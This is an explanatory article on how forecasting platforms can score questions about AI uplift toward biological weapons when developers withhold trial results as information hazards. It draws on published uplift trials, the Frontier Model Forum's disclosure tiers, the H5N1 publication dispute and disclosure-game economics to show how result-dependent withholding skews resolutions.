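# Resolving forecasting questions about AI uplift when the findings are withheld as information hazards

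## Forecasting questions, AI uplift and information hazards

A forecasting question is a question about a future event that people answer with a probability. Somebody later establishes what happened and scores the answers. Forecasting websites collect these probabilities from thousands of volunteers. Prediction markets derive them from the prices at which people trade contracts that pay out if the event occurs.

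Some forecasting questions about artificial intelligence (AI) misuse concern whether, and by how much, a chatbot can help an untrained person make progress towards a biological or chemical weapon, or help an intruder break into a computer network. Researchers call this help uplift and can measure it by experiment. But a company or government that has run the experiment may withhold the findings because it judges that they would be useful to an attacker. The forecasts then go unscored or are scored against the wrong answer.

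### What a question needs

A usable question has a proposition that will turn out true or false, and a deadline. It also names a resolution source (the document or body that settles the matter) and has a resolver (the person or panel who applies the question's wording to the evidence). The resolver's official decision is the resolution. If no qualifying evidence turns up, the resolver follows a default rule, which the question also needs, and either enters No or voids the question. Voiding a question means cancelling it so that no forecast on it counts.

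Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares these terms to a legal contract. If two careful readers understand a question differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus therefore asks question writers to define their terms pedantically, name an authoritative source, and write fall-back criteria in case that source stops publishing. It also recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether its criteria came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" struggles to pass, because even perfect foresight would not settle what counts as decline. The test is a good check on a question's wording, but it does not show whether an ordinary resolver will be able to find out the answer.

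A market dispute shows how much that can matter. In 2006 the exchange TradeSports listed a contract that would pay $100 if North Korea launched a test missile that left its airspace by 31 July. North Korea fired test missiles on 4 July, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The exchange could not get it, so the contract expired at $0. In *A Predictions Markets Mess* (2006), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow complained that such markets no longer predict whether a launch occurs, "just whether the DoD would acknowledge it". The exchange's spokesman, quoted in Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021), said the department regarded the specifics as "a matter of national intelligence/security".

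Gil is fairly relaxed about the case. Traders seem to have priced the contract as though any launch would be confirmed, so their prices still provided a forecast of the launch, and the traders bore the loss. But as Gil also points out, once traders expect a launch to go unconfirmed, their prices no longer forecast the launch itself.

Metaculus would probably have handled the same silence differently. Its *Question Approval Checklist* requires moderators to ask whether a question is about the named source's behaviour (when will the World Health Organization announce the end of a pandemic?) or about a fact that the source is only used to establish. Unless the question's author stresses otherwise, Metaculus assumes that the fact is what matters. If the available material lacks information about the fact, administrators can resolve the question as "Ambiguous", which leaves every forecast unscored.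 TradeSports in effect defaulted to No, while Metaculus' practice is closer to voiding the question. Gil notes, however, that voiding wastes the work of people who researched the question and discourages them from trying the next one.

For its most important questions, Metaculus can also appoint a Resolution Council, a named person or group with authority to decide how they resolve. A council is useful when the wording is in dispute, but it does not by itself give anyone access to withheld findings.

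### How a forecast earns its score

The most familiar score for probabilities comes from weather forecasting, in Glenn Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he wanted a scoring method that would not tempt forecasters to state anything other than what they believed. For a yes-or-no question the score, in the form now common, is

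B = (p − o)²

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to Yes, and o is 1 if the question resolves Yes and 0 if it resolves No. Lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is Yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is No.

The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 80% and says so, she expects a score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If she rounds up to certainty, she expects 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, which is worse. She also expects 0.20 if she lowers her answer to 60%.

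Brier's original score adds the squared errors for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. On that scale, his ten sample forecasts of rain scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

The forecaster controls only one of the two numbers in the formula, p. The resolver enters the other, and the formula still produces a score if that entry is wrong.

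### What uplift is, and how researchers look for it

Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have an AI system and people who have only ordinary resources, when both groups attempt the same task. If 10 of 100 people finish with the system and 5 of 100 finish without it, the uplift is five percentage points by subtraction or a doubling by division. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines uplift for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the marginal increase in a non-expert's ability that a model brings over public tools alone.

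Not every study measures uplift over public tools alone. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running one, and heard of comparison groups with basic internet search, with other software, and with human experts to consult. The developer's trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared a new model, Beam, with another AI model, Kimi K3. A null result in that comparison means that Beam adds nothing over Kimi K3, but doesn't show what either model adds over a search engine.

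There are three main kinds of evidence. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to use either the AI system or ordinary resources, which can show that access caused a difference for those people, on that task, with that model. A benchmark tests the model's knowledge or reasoning on a fixed set of problems, which it answers without human help. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model, and a success shows that the model can provide it.

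Only trials measure uplift directly. Benchmarks test the model without a user. Gupta and colleagues write that red-teaming is good for "existence proofs" but gives no stable basis for deciding whether a population of non-experts would do better with the model than without it. Trials have their own weaknesses. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how models respond to risky biological requests, describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Researchers also cannot recruit real terrorists, so they use students and professionals instead, and Paskov and colleagues warn that these participants differ from attackers in motives and constraints.

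The choice of task can reverse the answer to a question about uplift. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and 5.2% of those with models completed the core workflow, against 6.6% of those with the internet only. A forecast of "at least a doubling" would have been right for the first study and wrong for the second. Laboratory work also draws on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally acquire over years, so *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) uses a separate term, "real uplift", for gains in the laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*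 (2026) warns against comparing the two sorts of estimate directly and against applying one figure to every kind of attacker. Lone actors gain information but still lack hands-on skill, while an organised group can pool what its members know.

A negative result also proves less than a positive one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". A No resolution on an uplift question therefore reflects the result of a particular trial and doesn't establish that the model is safe.

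### Why true findings can be dangerous

Such results are withheld as information hazards, a term whose standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. His definition excludes false information, though that can also cause harm.

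Three distinctions in Bostrom's typology matter most for uplift. The most obvious hazard is detailed information about how to do something, which Bostrom calls a data hazard. His examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Knowing only that something can be done can also be hazardous, and Bostrom treats this as part of what he calls idea hazard. Sometimes merely demonstrating that a thing is possible, as with the nuclear bomb, makes it more likely that somebody else will try to copy it and succeed. An attention hazard arises when someone points out promising ways of doing harm, even if the information is already public, because this shortens an adversary's search through countless possibilities.

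An uplift trial can produce all of these hazards. The transcripts of a model's best advice are a hazard of detail. The finding that novices with the model did twice as well as those without it is, at most, a hazard of existence. Saying which stage of the work the model helped with most draws attention to that stage.

These differences matter to forecasters because a resolver needs only one word, Yes or No. If only the details are hazardous, a sponsor could publish that answer and withhold everything else. The resolver has to go without it only if the answer itself is hazardous or the sponsor has another motive for silence. Bostrom's paper cannot settle how often the answer itself is hazardous, because he set out to catalogue the hazards and expressly did not try to determine how common or serious they are, or how they compare with the benefits of openness. He observes that clumsy suppression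 often backfires, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that there is something worth finding.

### A question whose answer may stay secret

Suppose that a forecasting platform opens the following question:

> By 31 December 2027, will a randomised trial find that novices given a frontier model complete a harmless stand-in laboratory workflow at least twice as often as novices given only internet access?

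A novice is a person with little or no laboratory experience, and a frontier model is one of the most capable AI systems at the time of the trial. The stand-in workflow is a series of laboratory tasks that requires the same skills as dangerous work but produces nothing dangerous. "Twice as often" compares the share of each group that finishes the workflow. A result of 12% against 6% resolves the question Yes, and 11% against 6% resolves it No, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. A Yes also requires at least one person in the group with the model to finish. Without this rule, the question would resolve Yes if nobody in either group finished, because zero is at least twice zero.

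The trial by Hong and colleagues had roughly this design and would have resolved such a question No, though the margin was narrower than it looks in percentages. Four of the 77 people with models finished, compared with five of the 76 without, so seven more completions in the first group would have changed the answer to Yes.

The resolution source is the trial's report of its results, and the resolver is a panel that the platform appoints. The platform can choose either No or void as the default rule, but it has to choose before forecasting starts.

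Suppose further that exactly one such trial takes place before the deadline, and that its sponsor may withhold the result. Withholding is plausible. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with their interviewees, and three of these were not expected to be published, owing to proprietary or security concerns.

The question passes the Clairvoyance Test because by the deadline the trial either has found a doubling or has not. The people who ran it, their sponsor, and perhaps a few officials know the answer, but the resolver may never see it. If the sponsor says nothing and the others are not free to disclose the result, the resolver cannot tell a Yes from a No and has only the default rule to go on. Suppose a forecaster said 80% and the trial did find a doubling. She should score 0.04, but she gets 0.64 if the default is No and no score if the default is to void the question.

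## What is withheld from uplift studies, and by what rule

A sponsor that wants to keep an uplift result from attackers can remove passages from the report, publish a vague conclusion instead of the figures, postpone publication, show the findings only to a closed circle, or keep the trial's existence secret. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research that could be misused, grouped such restrictions by whether they change a communication's content, timing or distribution in its *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012).

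### What each kind of withholding leaves for a resolver

Resolving the example question requires only two completion rates and enough detail about the trial to show that it qualifies. The question may therefore still be resolvable after redaction, the removal of passages from a document that is otherwise published, even if the sponsor removes the laboratory protocol and every conversation with the model.

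If the sponsor reports only that it found no significant uplift, the answer to the question could still be yes or no. The question counts a doubling even if it is not statistically significant, and a small trial can easily find one. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which at such low completion rates is close to a doubling of the rate itself.

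Delayed publication is mostly an administrative problem. If the trial ends in October 2027 and the sponsor publishes a year later, the report still shows what the trial had found by the deadline, so a platform that waits can use it to resolve the question. A platform that resolves the question in January 2028 has to apply its default rule and may later learn that its resolution was wrong.

When a sponsor shares the result with a closed circle, some people outside the organisation know the answer, and one of them might be free to vouch for it. If the sponsor keeps even the trial's existence secret, the resolver does not know that there is anyone to ask. She cannot tell whether a secret trial found a doubling or nobody ran a trial. If the question defaults to No, it resolves No in either case, and nobody has a reason to reopen it.

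### The Frontier Model Forum's tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, proposed three levels of disclosure for biological safety tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. The proposal covers uplift studies, red-teaming and benchmarks. The Forum says reports on such tests can create information hazards and attention hazards, and it would widen access to an item only where there is high confidence that doing so is safe.

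| Tier | Who sees it | Items with a fixed tier | Items whose tier may depend on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; scientific domain; high-level methods; methods and results for public benchmarks; profile of participants; limitations | Models tested; example tasks; method of analysis; key high-level findings |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | In-depth methods | Full threat models (accounts of who might attack and how); detailed analysis of results; outline of any enhancements made to the model |
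| 3 | Those responsible for guarding against the risk, such as the developer | Training data; private datasets | Specific vulnerabilities of a model |

A report containing everything in the top tier would resolve the example question. It would show that the study was a randomised trial on novices, name the model, and give the completion rates, since the Forum wants reports of studies with human participants to include the participants' performance. The Forum would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or fully private, but a resolver can usually settle a question without them.

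The last column of the table shows that eight of the eighteen items can move to another tier because of what the test found. This is a problem because one of them, "key high-level findings", contains the answer. Footnotes allow similar discretion over the exact branch of biology and the description of the participants. The Forum suggests that details of a vulnerability might be shared more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months, but it suggests no such period for a high-level finding.

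The Forum also reports that some experts think developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability (an "inability" claim). If the capability is absent, the details are less useful to an attacker. Outsiders also have more need to check the claim, because the case for releasing the model may rest on it. When a test instead shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that triggers safeguards under a developer's safety framework), the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish something like an overall risk level.

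This is a reasonable safety policy, because a mistaken claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability can put that model into public use, while a false alarm mainly loses the developer money and inconveniences its customers. But it also produces result-dependent withholding, in which the finding determines whether the public sees it, and this biases the public record towards No. In the example question, if a trial finds 6% against 6%, the developer publishes both figures and the resolver enters No. If it finds 18% against 6%, the developer publishes only the words "high risk". The resolver cannot enter Yes on that basis, because a risk level also reflects the developer's judgement about many factors other than the ratio, such as safeguards and likely attackers.

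The Forum's recommendations are not binding, and it calls them preliminary and general rather than absolute, so a forecaster cannot assume that a particular sponsor will follow them.

### The H5N1 papers

Biologists argued about the same choice in 2011 and 2012, over research on H5N1, a bird flu virus that seldom infects people but had killed 357 of the 604 people with confirmed infections by May 2012. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, separately altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for humans. Both teams had US government funding. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

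Fouchier had already told a conference in Malta about his result in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes his description of the virus as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The headline finding was public before the NSABB began its review in October 2011.

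In December the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the experimental details that would let somebody repeat the work. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) points out that the board had no legal power to insist. The journals agreed conditionally, and *Science* wanted a written plan for getting the missing details to responsible scientists who needed them, such as those watching for dangerous mutations in wild birds.

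Nobody produced a workable plan. Experts at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 identified legal obstacles, including an international agreement under which countries supply virus samples in return for a share of the benefits of research. Some of those countries might have seen restricted results as a breach of the agreement and supplied fewer samples, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (Gottron and Shea, 2012). When the NSABB met again in March and asked about progress, officials said they had not yet identified a secure mechanism.

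The board then reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after further revision. Both papers appeared that spring and summer without the redactions the board had first requested. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) attributes the change mainly to clarifications in the manuscripts, new evidence about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. The majority concluded that the data would not immediately enable misuse, while the six dissenters thought Fouchier's would. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp 2012) quotes a blunter explanation from one board member, Ken Berns, who said officials "couldn't make redaction work". Both accounts are probably true. Without a way to limit the details to selected readers, the board had to choose between publishing in full and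 withholding them from people who could have used them to protect public health, and the revisions made full publication easier to accept. *Nature*'s editors decided not to consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future.

The dispute was only about the method, so it would have mattered little to a forecaster. A question might have asked whether researchers would report by the end of 2011 that they had made H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. The Malta announcement would have been enough for a Yes, and so would the redacted version that the board proposed, because the board wanted the public to know the result. Until then, scientists had been unsure whether the virus could adapt in this way, and the answer affected preparations for a pandemic.

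An uplift finding alone gives away more of the method than the findings of the flu papers did. Someone who learned that airborne H5N1 was possible still needed a method, a laboratory and considerable skill, but if a study reports that a named, publicly available model doubled novices' success, readers know which tool to use, and the method is largely to ask it for help. Uplift findings may be easier to share with those who must act on them, though, because these are mostly the developer and a few government agencies, whereas flu surveillance involves laboratories all over the world.

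### What three published studies disclosed

Published uplift studies show how much detail researchers have been willing to release, but they are a selected sample because they exclude studies that were withheld entirely.

The smallest study is a pilot from Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each had two attempts at a three-day procedure, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck. Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt. After two attempts, four with the model and three without it had finished. The researchers tested the samples for the protein and confirmed success for three people with the model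 and two without it.

A question about doubling would resolve Yes on the first of these counts and No on the other two. Readers can check this because the paper prints a pass-or-fail record for every participant on every day. They can also find a slip, since the text gives the internet group one extra finisher on the second attempt and the record shows two. If the researchers had released only their conclusion, that the results were "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring", readers could not have seen that the answer depends on which outcome is counted. The paper does not print the participants' conversations with the model. The researchers also argue that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of a single yes-or-no inference, which is sensible science but does not help someone resolve a forecasting question.

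The trial by Hong and colleagues, run by the research organisation Active Site, was far more ambitious. According to METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, it cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five laboratory tasks, three of which made up the core workflow. The group with models could use several companies' systems with their safety classifiers switched off. Besides the near-identical completion rates for the core workflow, the researchers reported that this group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, at which 68.8% succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that models raised success on a typical one by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a doubling, so the true effect could be that large even though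 the observed result would resolve the example question No.

Active Site registered its design in advance and published its analysis plan and code, but not the participants' transcripts. It also disclosed that it had lowered the pass mark for one of the core tasks after the study, though before the analysts knew who had been in which group. A resolver would want to know about that change. Publication needed permission from an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, which assessed the risks and authorised it. The Frontier Model Forum, which had helped to pay for the trial, held one seat on the board. Hong and colleagues do not state what result would have led the board to refuse.

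Their openness allowed forecasts to be scored. Experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records on earlier questions) had predicted that the completion rate would more than double, from 12% without models to 27% with them. They were wrong about both rates and about the ratio. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that participants in its study gave much closer estimates of biological risk after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

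The unpublished transcripts and laboratory notebooks also helped explain why participants failed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, reported on them in November 2026. Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked at a task in which participants had to choose the right materials before assembling them by hand. The original coding had 56 people with models choosing correctly, but only 29 of them had used both the right materials and the right method. Many of the 56 had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people succeeded, which is 41% of the 29. The original coding implied a rate about half as high, which made manual skill seem to be the obstacle.

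The models' frequent bad advice was therefore partly to blame. The 41% is best read as an upper limit, since people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway. This should change forecasts for the next trial, though not this trial's resolution, because the completion counts stay the same. SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models no longer made several of the consequential mistakes, so someone with access to the transcripts had good reason to expect more uplift next time, while someone with only the published paper had less reason to.

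Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They recruited 57 novices for eight sets of computer-based problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. People with models did better on seven of the eight. Their accuracy was over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without, or roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds (right answers to wrong ones). A question about whether accuracy doubled would resolve Yes on either measure, but a question about whether it quadrupled would resolve Yes on the headline figure and No on the percentages. Sponsors therefore have good reason to publish the two rates and not just their ratio.

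This was a clearly positive finding, and the researchers published it knowing it was hazardous. In their impact statement, they acknowledge an attention hazard, since people with little training could learn from the paper that models can bring them to expert level on these problems. They argue that concealment would have hampered people trying to build safeguards. They left out operational detail and kept some of the test sets private, but they gave scores, named the main models and reported that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Under the Forum's scheme, evidence that models are exploitable may go to trusted networks, even if it names no model or method. Scale AI and SecureBio put theirs in a public paper, so results that sound dangerous are not always withheld.

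### Reasons other than hazard

Sponsors also withhold material for reasons other than hazard, and the Forum's tiers mix some of these reasons with hazard. The Forum lists "proprietary" benchmarks among the things to share only within trusted networks, and gives both commercial concerns and misuse as reasons to keep training data private. The distinction matters to a resolver because a trade secret is usually in the methods or the data, so a company can protect it and still publish two completion rates.

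Keeping test questions private is also good practice whatever a study finds, and researchers can still publish the scores. If the questions appear online, developers may train later models on them, knowingly or not, and high scores will then reflect memory instead of ability. Human participants can also find them. A few people in the Scale AI and SecureBio study found questions from two public test sets in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those sets early.

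Embarrassment is harder to document, because sponsors do not offer it as a reason. A developer whose model doubles novices' success faces bad publicity, expensive safeguards and perhaps a postponed release. The same result also gives the developer its strongest safety argument for not publishing, so outsiders cannot tell from a refusal alone which reason mattered more, and the developer may not be sure either. What it withholds is some evidence of its motive. Hazard is a convincing reason to withhold transcripts of a model's best advice, but a weaker reason to withhold a single ratio from a harmless task, particularly if the same developer published the ratio when it was close to one.

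## How result-dependent withholding distorts a resolution

Result-dependent withholding can mislead a forecasting platform even if every published result is true. Suppose the trial in the example question has a 0.30 chance of finding a doubling. The sponsor publishes a positive result (a doubling) with probability 0.4 and a null result (here, anything short of a doubling) with probability 0.9. Nobody has measured these publication rates for uplift trials, so these are round figures that follow the direction of the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, under which an alarming finding may stay private.

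### What silence implies

In 100 trials of this kind, the average outcome would be:

| | Sponsor publishes | Sponsor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| No doubling | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Of the 25 silent sponsors, 18 have found a doubling. A forecaster who knows that the trial has finished and that no report is coming should therefore raise her probability from 30% to 72%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure:

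P(doubling | silence) = (0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72

The sponsor withholds a positive result with probability 0.6 and a null result with probability 0.1. Silence is therefore six times as likely after a positive result, so it multiplies the odds of a doubling by six, from 3:7 to 18:7.

If the question resolves No when nothing is published, the resolver records No in exactly those cases where the true answer is probably Yes. Of the 30 trials that found a doubling, the resolver records 18 as No.

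### What each default rule rewards

A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives a 12% chance happen 12% of the time, and so on for every other percentage. If the true result always settled the example question, the calibrated forecast would be 0.30. If the question resolves No when nothing is published, only the 12 published doublings in 100 trials count as Yes, so the calibrated forecast falls to 0.12. If the question is voided when nothing is published, 75 trials remain and 12 of them are doublings, so the calibrated forecast is 0.16.

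Brier scores turn this gap into an incentive. Take two forecasters on a platform where silence resolves No. One says 0.30, which is the true chance of a doubling, and the other says 0.12. Their expected scores, where lower is better, are:

Says 0.30: 0.12 × (0.30 − 1)² + 0.88 × (0.30 − 0)² = 0.138

Says 0.12: 0.12 × (0.12 − 1)² + 0.88 × (0.12 − 0)² = 0.106

The forecaster who is right about the trial loses, although she would have won by 0.210 to 0.242 (lower scores are better) if the true result had settled the question. Voiding also penalises her, but less. Over the questions that are not voided, she expects a score of 0.154, while someone who forecasts 0.16 expects 0.134.

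The Brier score is working as intended here, because it rewards an honest forecast of whatever the resolver will enter. The 12% is an estimate of how likely the sponsor is to publish a dangerous result, but readers will take it as an estimate of how dangerous the model is, since the platform displays it beside a question about whether a trial will find a doubling. The platform's calibration checks would not reveal the problem, because about 12 in every 100 such questions would resolve Yes, as forecast.

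### Other publication rates

Write q for the chance that the trial finds a doubling, a for the chance that the sponsor publishes a positive result, and b for the chance that it publishes a null one. Then:

P(doubling | silence) = q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + (1 − q)(1 − b)]

Calibrated forecast if silence resolves No = qa

Calibrated forecast if silence voids the question = qa / [qa + (1 − q)b]

The table keeps q at 0.30 and varies the publication rates.

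| Publishes a positive (a) | Publishes a null (b) | Chance of a doubling, given silence | Forecast if silence resolves No | Forecast if silence voids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

Resolving silence as No can lower the forecast but never raise it, because the probability of a published Yes, qa, is never larger than the probability of a Yes, q. Voiding the question can move the forecast either way, but doesn't distort it if the sponsor is as likely to publish a Yes result as a No result. In that case, silence is also no evidence of what the trial found.

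The last two rows show the reverse case, in which sponsors publicise alarming results and shelve null ones. An academic group that wants a striking paper or a company that sells safeguards might do this. The final row uses real publication rates from the social sciences. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, in *Publication bias in the social sciences* (2014), traced 221 survey experiments from a US grants programme that tracked both published and unpublished studies. About 60% of studies with strong results appeared in print, but only 20% of those with null results did, according to a digest from EASE, *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014). If uplift trials followed that pattern, silence would be mild evidence of a null result. Voiding would then be a worse default than resolving No, since voiding would raise the calibrated forecast to 56%, while resolving No would lower it to 18%.

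Neither default is better for every sponsor, but a reader who knows the publication rates can undo the distortion. If silence resolves No, she divides the forecast by a, the probability that a doubling would be published. With a = 0.4, a 12% forecast implies a 30% chance of a doubling. Without knowing a, she cannot tell whether 12% reflects a 30% chance and a secretive sponsor or a 15% chance and a fairly open one.

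Statisticians face the same difficulty when they combine published studies. In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) show how to correct estimates when the chance of publication for each kind of result is known. They also show how to estimate those chances from systematic replications or from large collections of studies on one subject. Uplift research has too few trials to estimate them well yet, and each sponsor may follow its own rule for withholding results.

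### Why silence should give the answer away

If an argument from economics held here, silence would be almost as informative as a published result. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates the argument with a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He may keep quiet but may not lie. If he puts no number on the box, buyers should conclude that it is empty, since a seller with three apples could have earned more by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should conclude that there are exactly six. The seller foresees this and states the true number.

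Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the buyer assumes that anything the salesman holds back is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase. Economists call this unravelling.

A developer that wants its model to look safe prefers to report a low uplift ratio. Suppose the possible ratios are 1, 1.5, 2 and 3. A developer that found 1 publishes. Outsiders then assume that a silent developer found at least 1.5, so a developer that found 1.5 also publishes, to avoid being suspected of a higher ratio. A developer that found 2 publishes for the same reason. Only a developer that found 3 has nothing to gain by publishing, so everyone can infer from its silence that it found 3.

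The example sponsor shelves 7 null results in 100 as well as the 18 doublings it hides, so readers can't tell which kind of result it has withheld. If it published every null result, they would know that any withheld result was a doubling.

A platform could use this logic by resolving the question Yes whenever the sponsor of a completed trial stays silent. With the example's rates, that would produce 7 wrong resolutions in 100, compared with 18 if silence resolves No. The rule would also give a sponsor with a null result a reason to publish it. But the platform would need to know that a trial had been completed, or it could resolve the question Yes when nobody had run one.

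### Why it often does not

Both proofs depend on that kind of knowledge. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", and he leaves the case where the buyer cannot do so to others.

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors do not know whether the manager has any information. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, a sender (here, the manager) with bad evidence can pretend to have none, and one who really has none cannot prove it.

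In the example, suppose there is only a 50% chance that anyone runs the trial. In 200 such cases, 100 trials take place and 25 of their sponsors stay silent, as before. The other 100 cases are silent because there was no trial. A trial found a doubling in only 18 of the 125 silent cases, so the probability that a trial found one when there is silence falls from 72% to 14%.

Unravelling doesn't restart from there. Even if sponsors published every null result and no positive ones, 30 of the 130 remaining cases of silence, or 23%, would involve a doubling. A sponsor with a doubling would still rather stay silent, because the other 100 cases keep outsiders' estimate at 23%, whereas publishing would make them certain.

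The cost of disclosure can also stop unravelling, because some senders with fairly good news will keep quiet if publishing costs them more than it gains. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) stresses that a small cost isn't enough. An information hazard also discourages publication, but for a simple ratio it is more likely to leave silence informative, because it applies mainly to positive results. If null results remain easy to publish, sponsors will publish them and silence will still suggest a doubling. The costs of publishing null results, such as staff time, legal review and the protection of trade secrets, do weaken that inference.

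Silence is also ambiguous when outsiders do not know which results the sponsor would like to hide. *Advisors with Hidden Motives* (2021) models a seller who sometimes wants the buyer to think well of an object and sometimes wants the reverse. A buyer who hears nothing cannot tell whether the seller is hiding good news or bad. In the example, suppose the sponsor is equally likely to follow the original publication rates (0.4 for positive results and 0.9 for null ones) or the reverse. On average it then publishes each kind of result 65% of the time, so the probability of a doubling after silence is still 30%, and outsiders learn nothing from the silence unless they know which kind of sponsor this is.

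### How people read silence in experiments

People may not infer what silence implies, even when they should. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game. A sender sees a secret number and can either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earns more for a higher guess, whatever the true number. In theory, the sender should reveal every number except the lowest, and the receiver should treat silence as a sign of the lowest number.

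Senders revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld. Senders predicted receivers' behavior accurately on average, and those who expected higher guesses withheld more. Withholding low numbers was therefore reasonable, given how much receivers trusted them.

*Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports an experiment with a version of this game that used numbers from 1 to 5. Senders revealed 57.2% of all numbers but only 16.5% of the 1s and 2s. If each number came up equally often, nearly four in five withheld numbers were 1s or 2s. Yet receivers who heard nothing guessed close to 3, the average of all five numbers, almost as though silence carried no information. When senders had two secret numbers and could reveal either or both, they disclosed 33.4% of the 1s and 2s because they expected receivers to become more suspicious,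 but receivers did not.

In the example, a forecaster would make the equivalent mistake by staying at 30% after hearing that the sponsor will publish nothing. Someone who takes the platform's No resolution at face value ends up even further from 72%.

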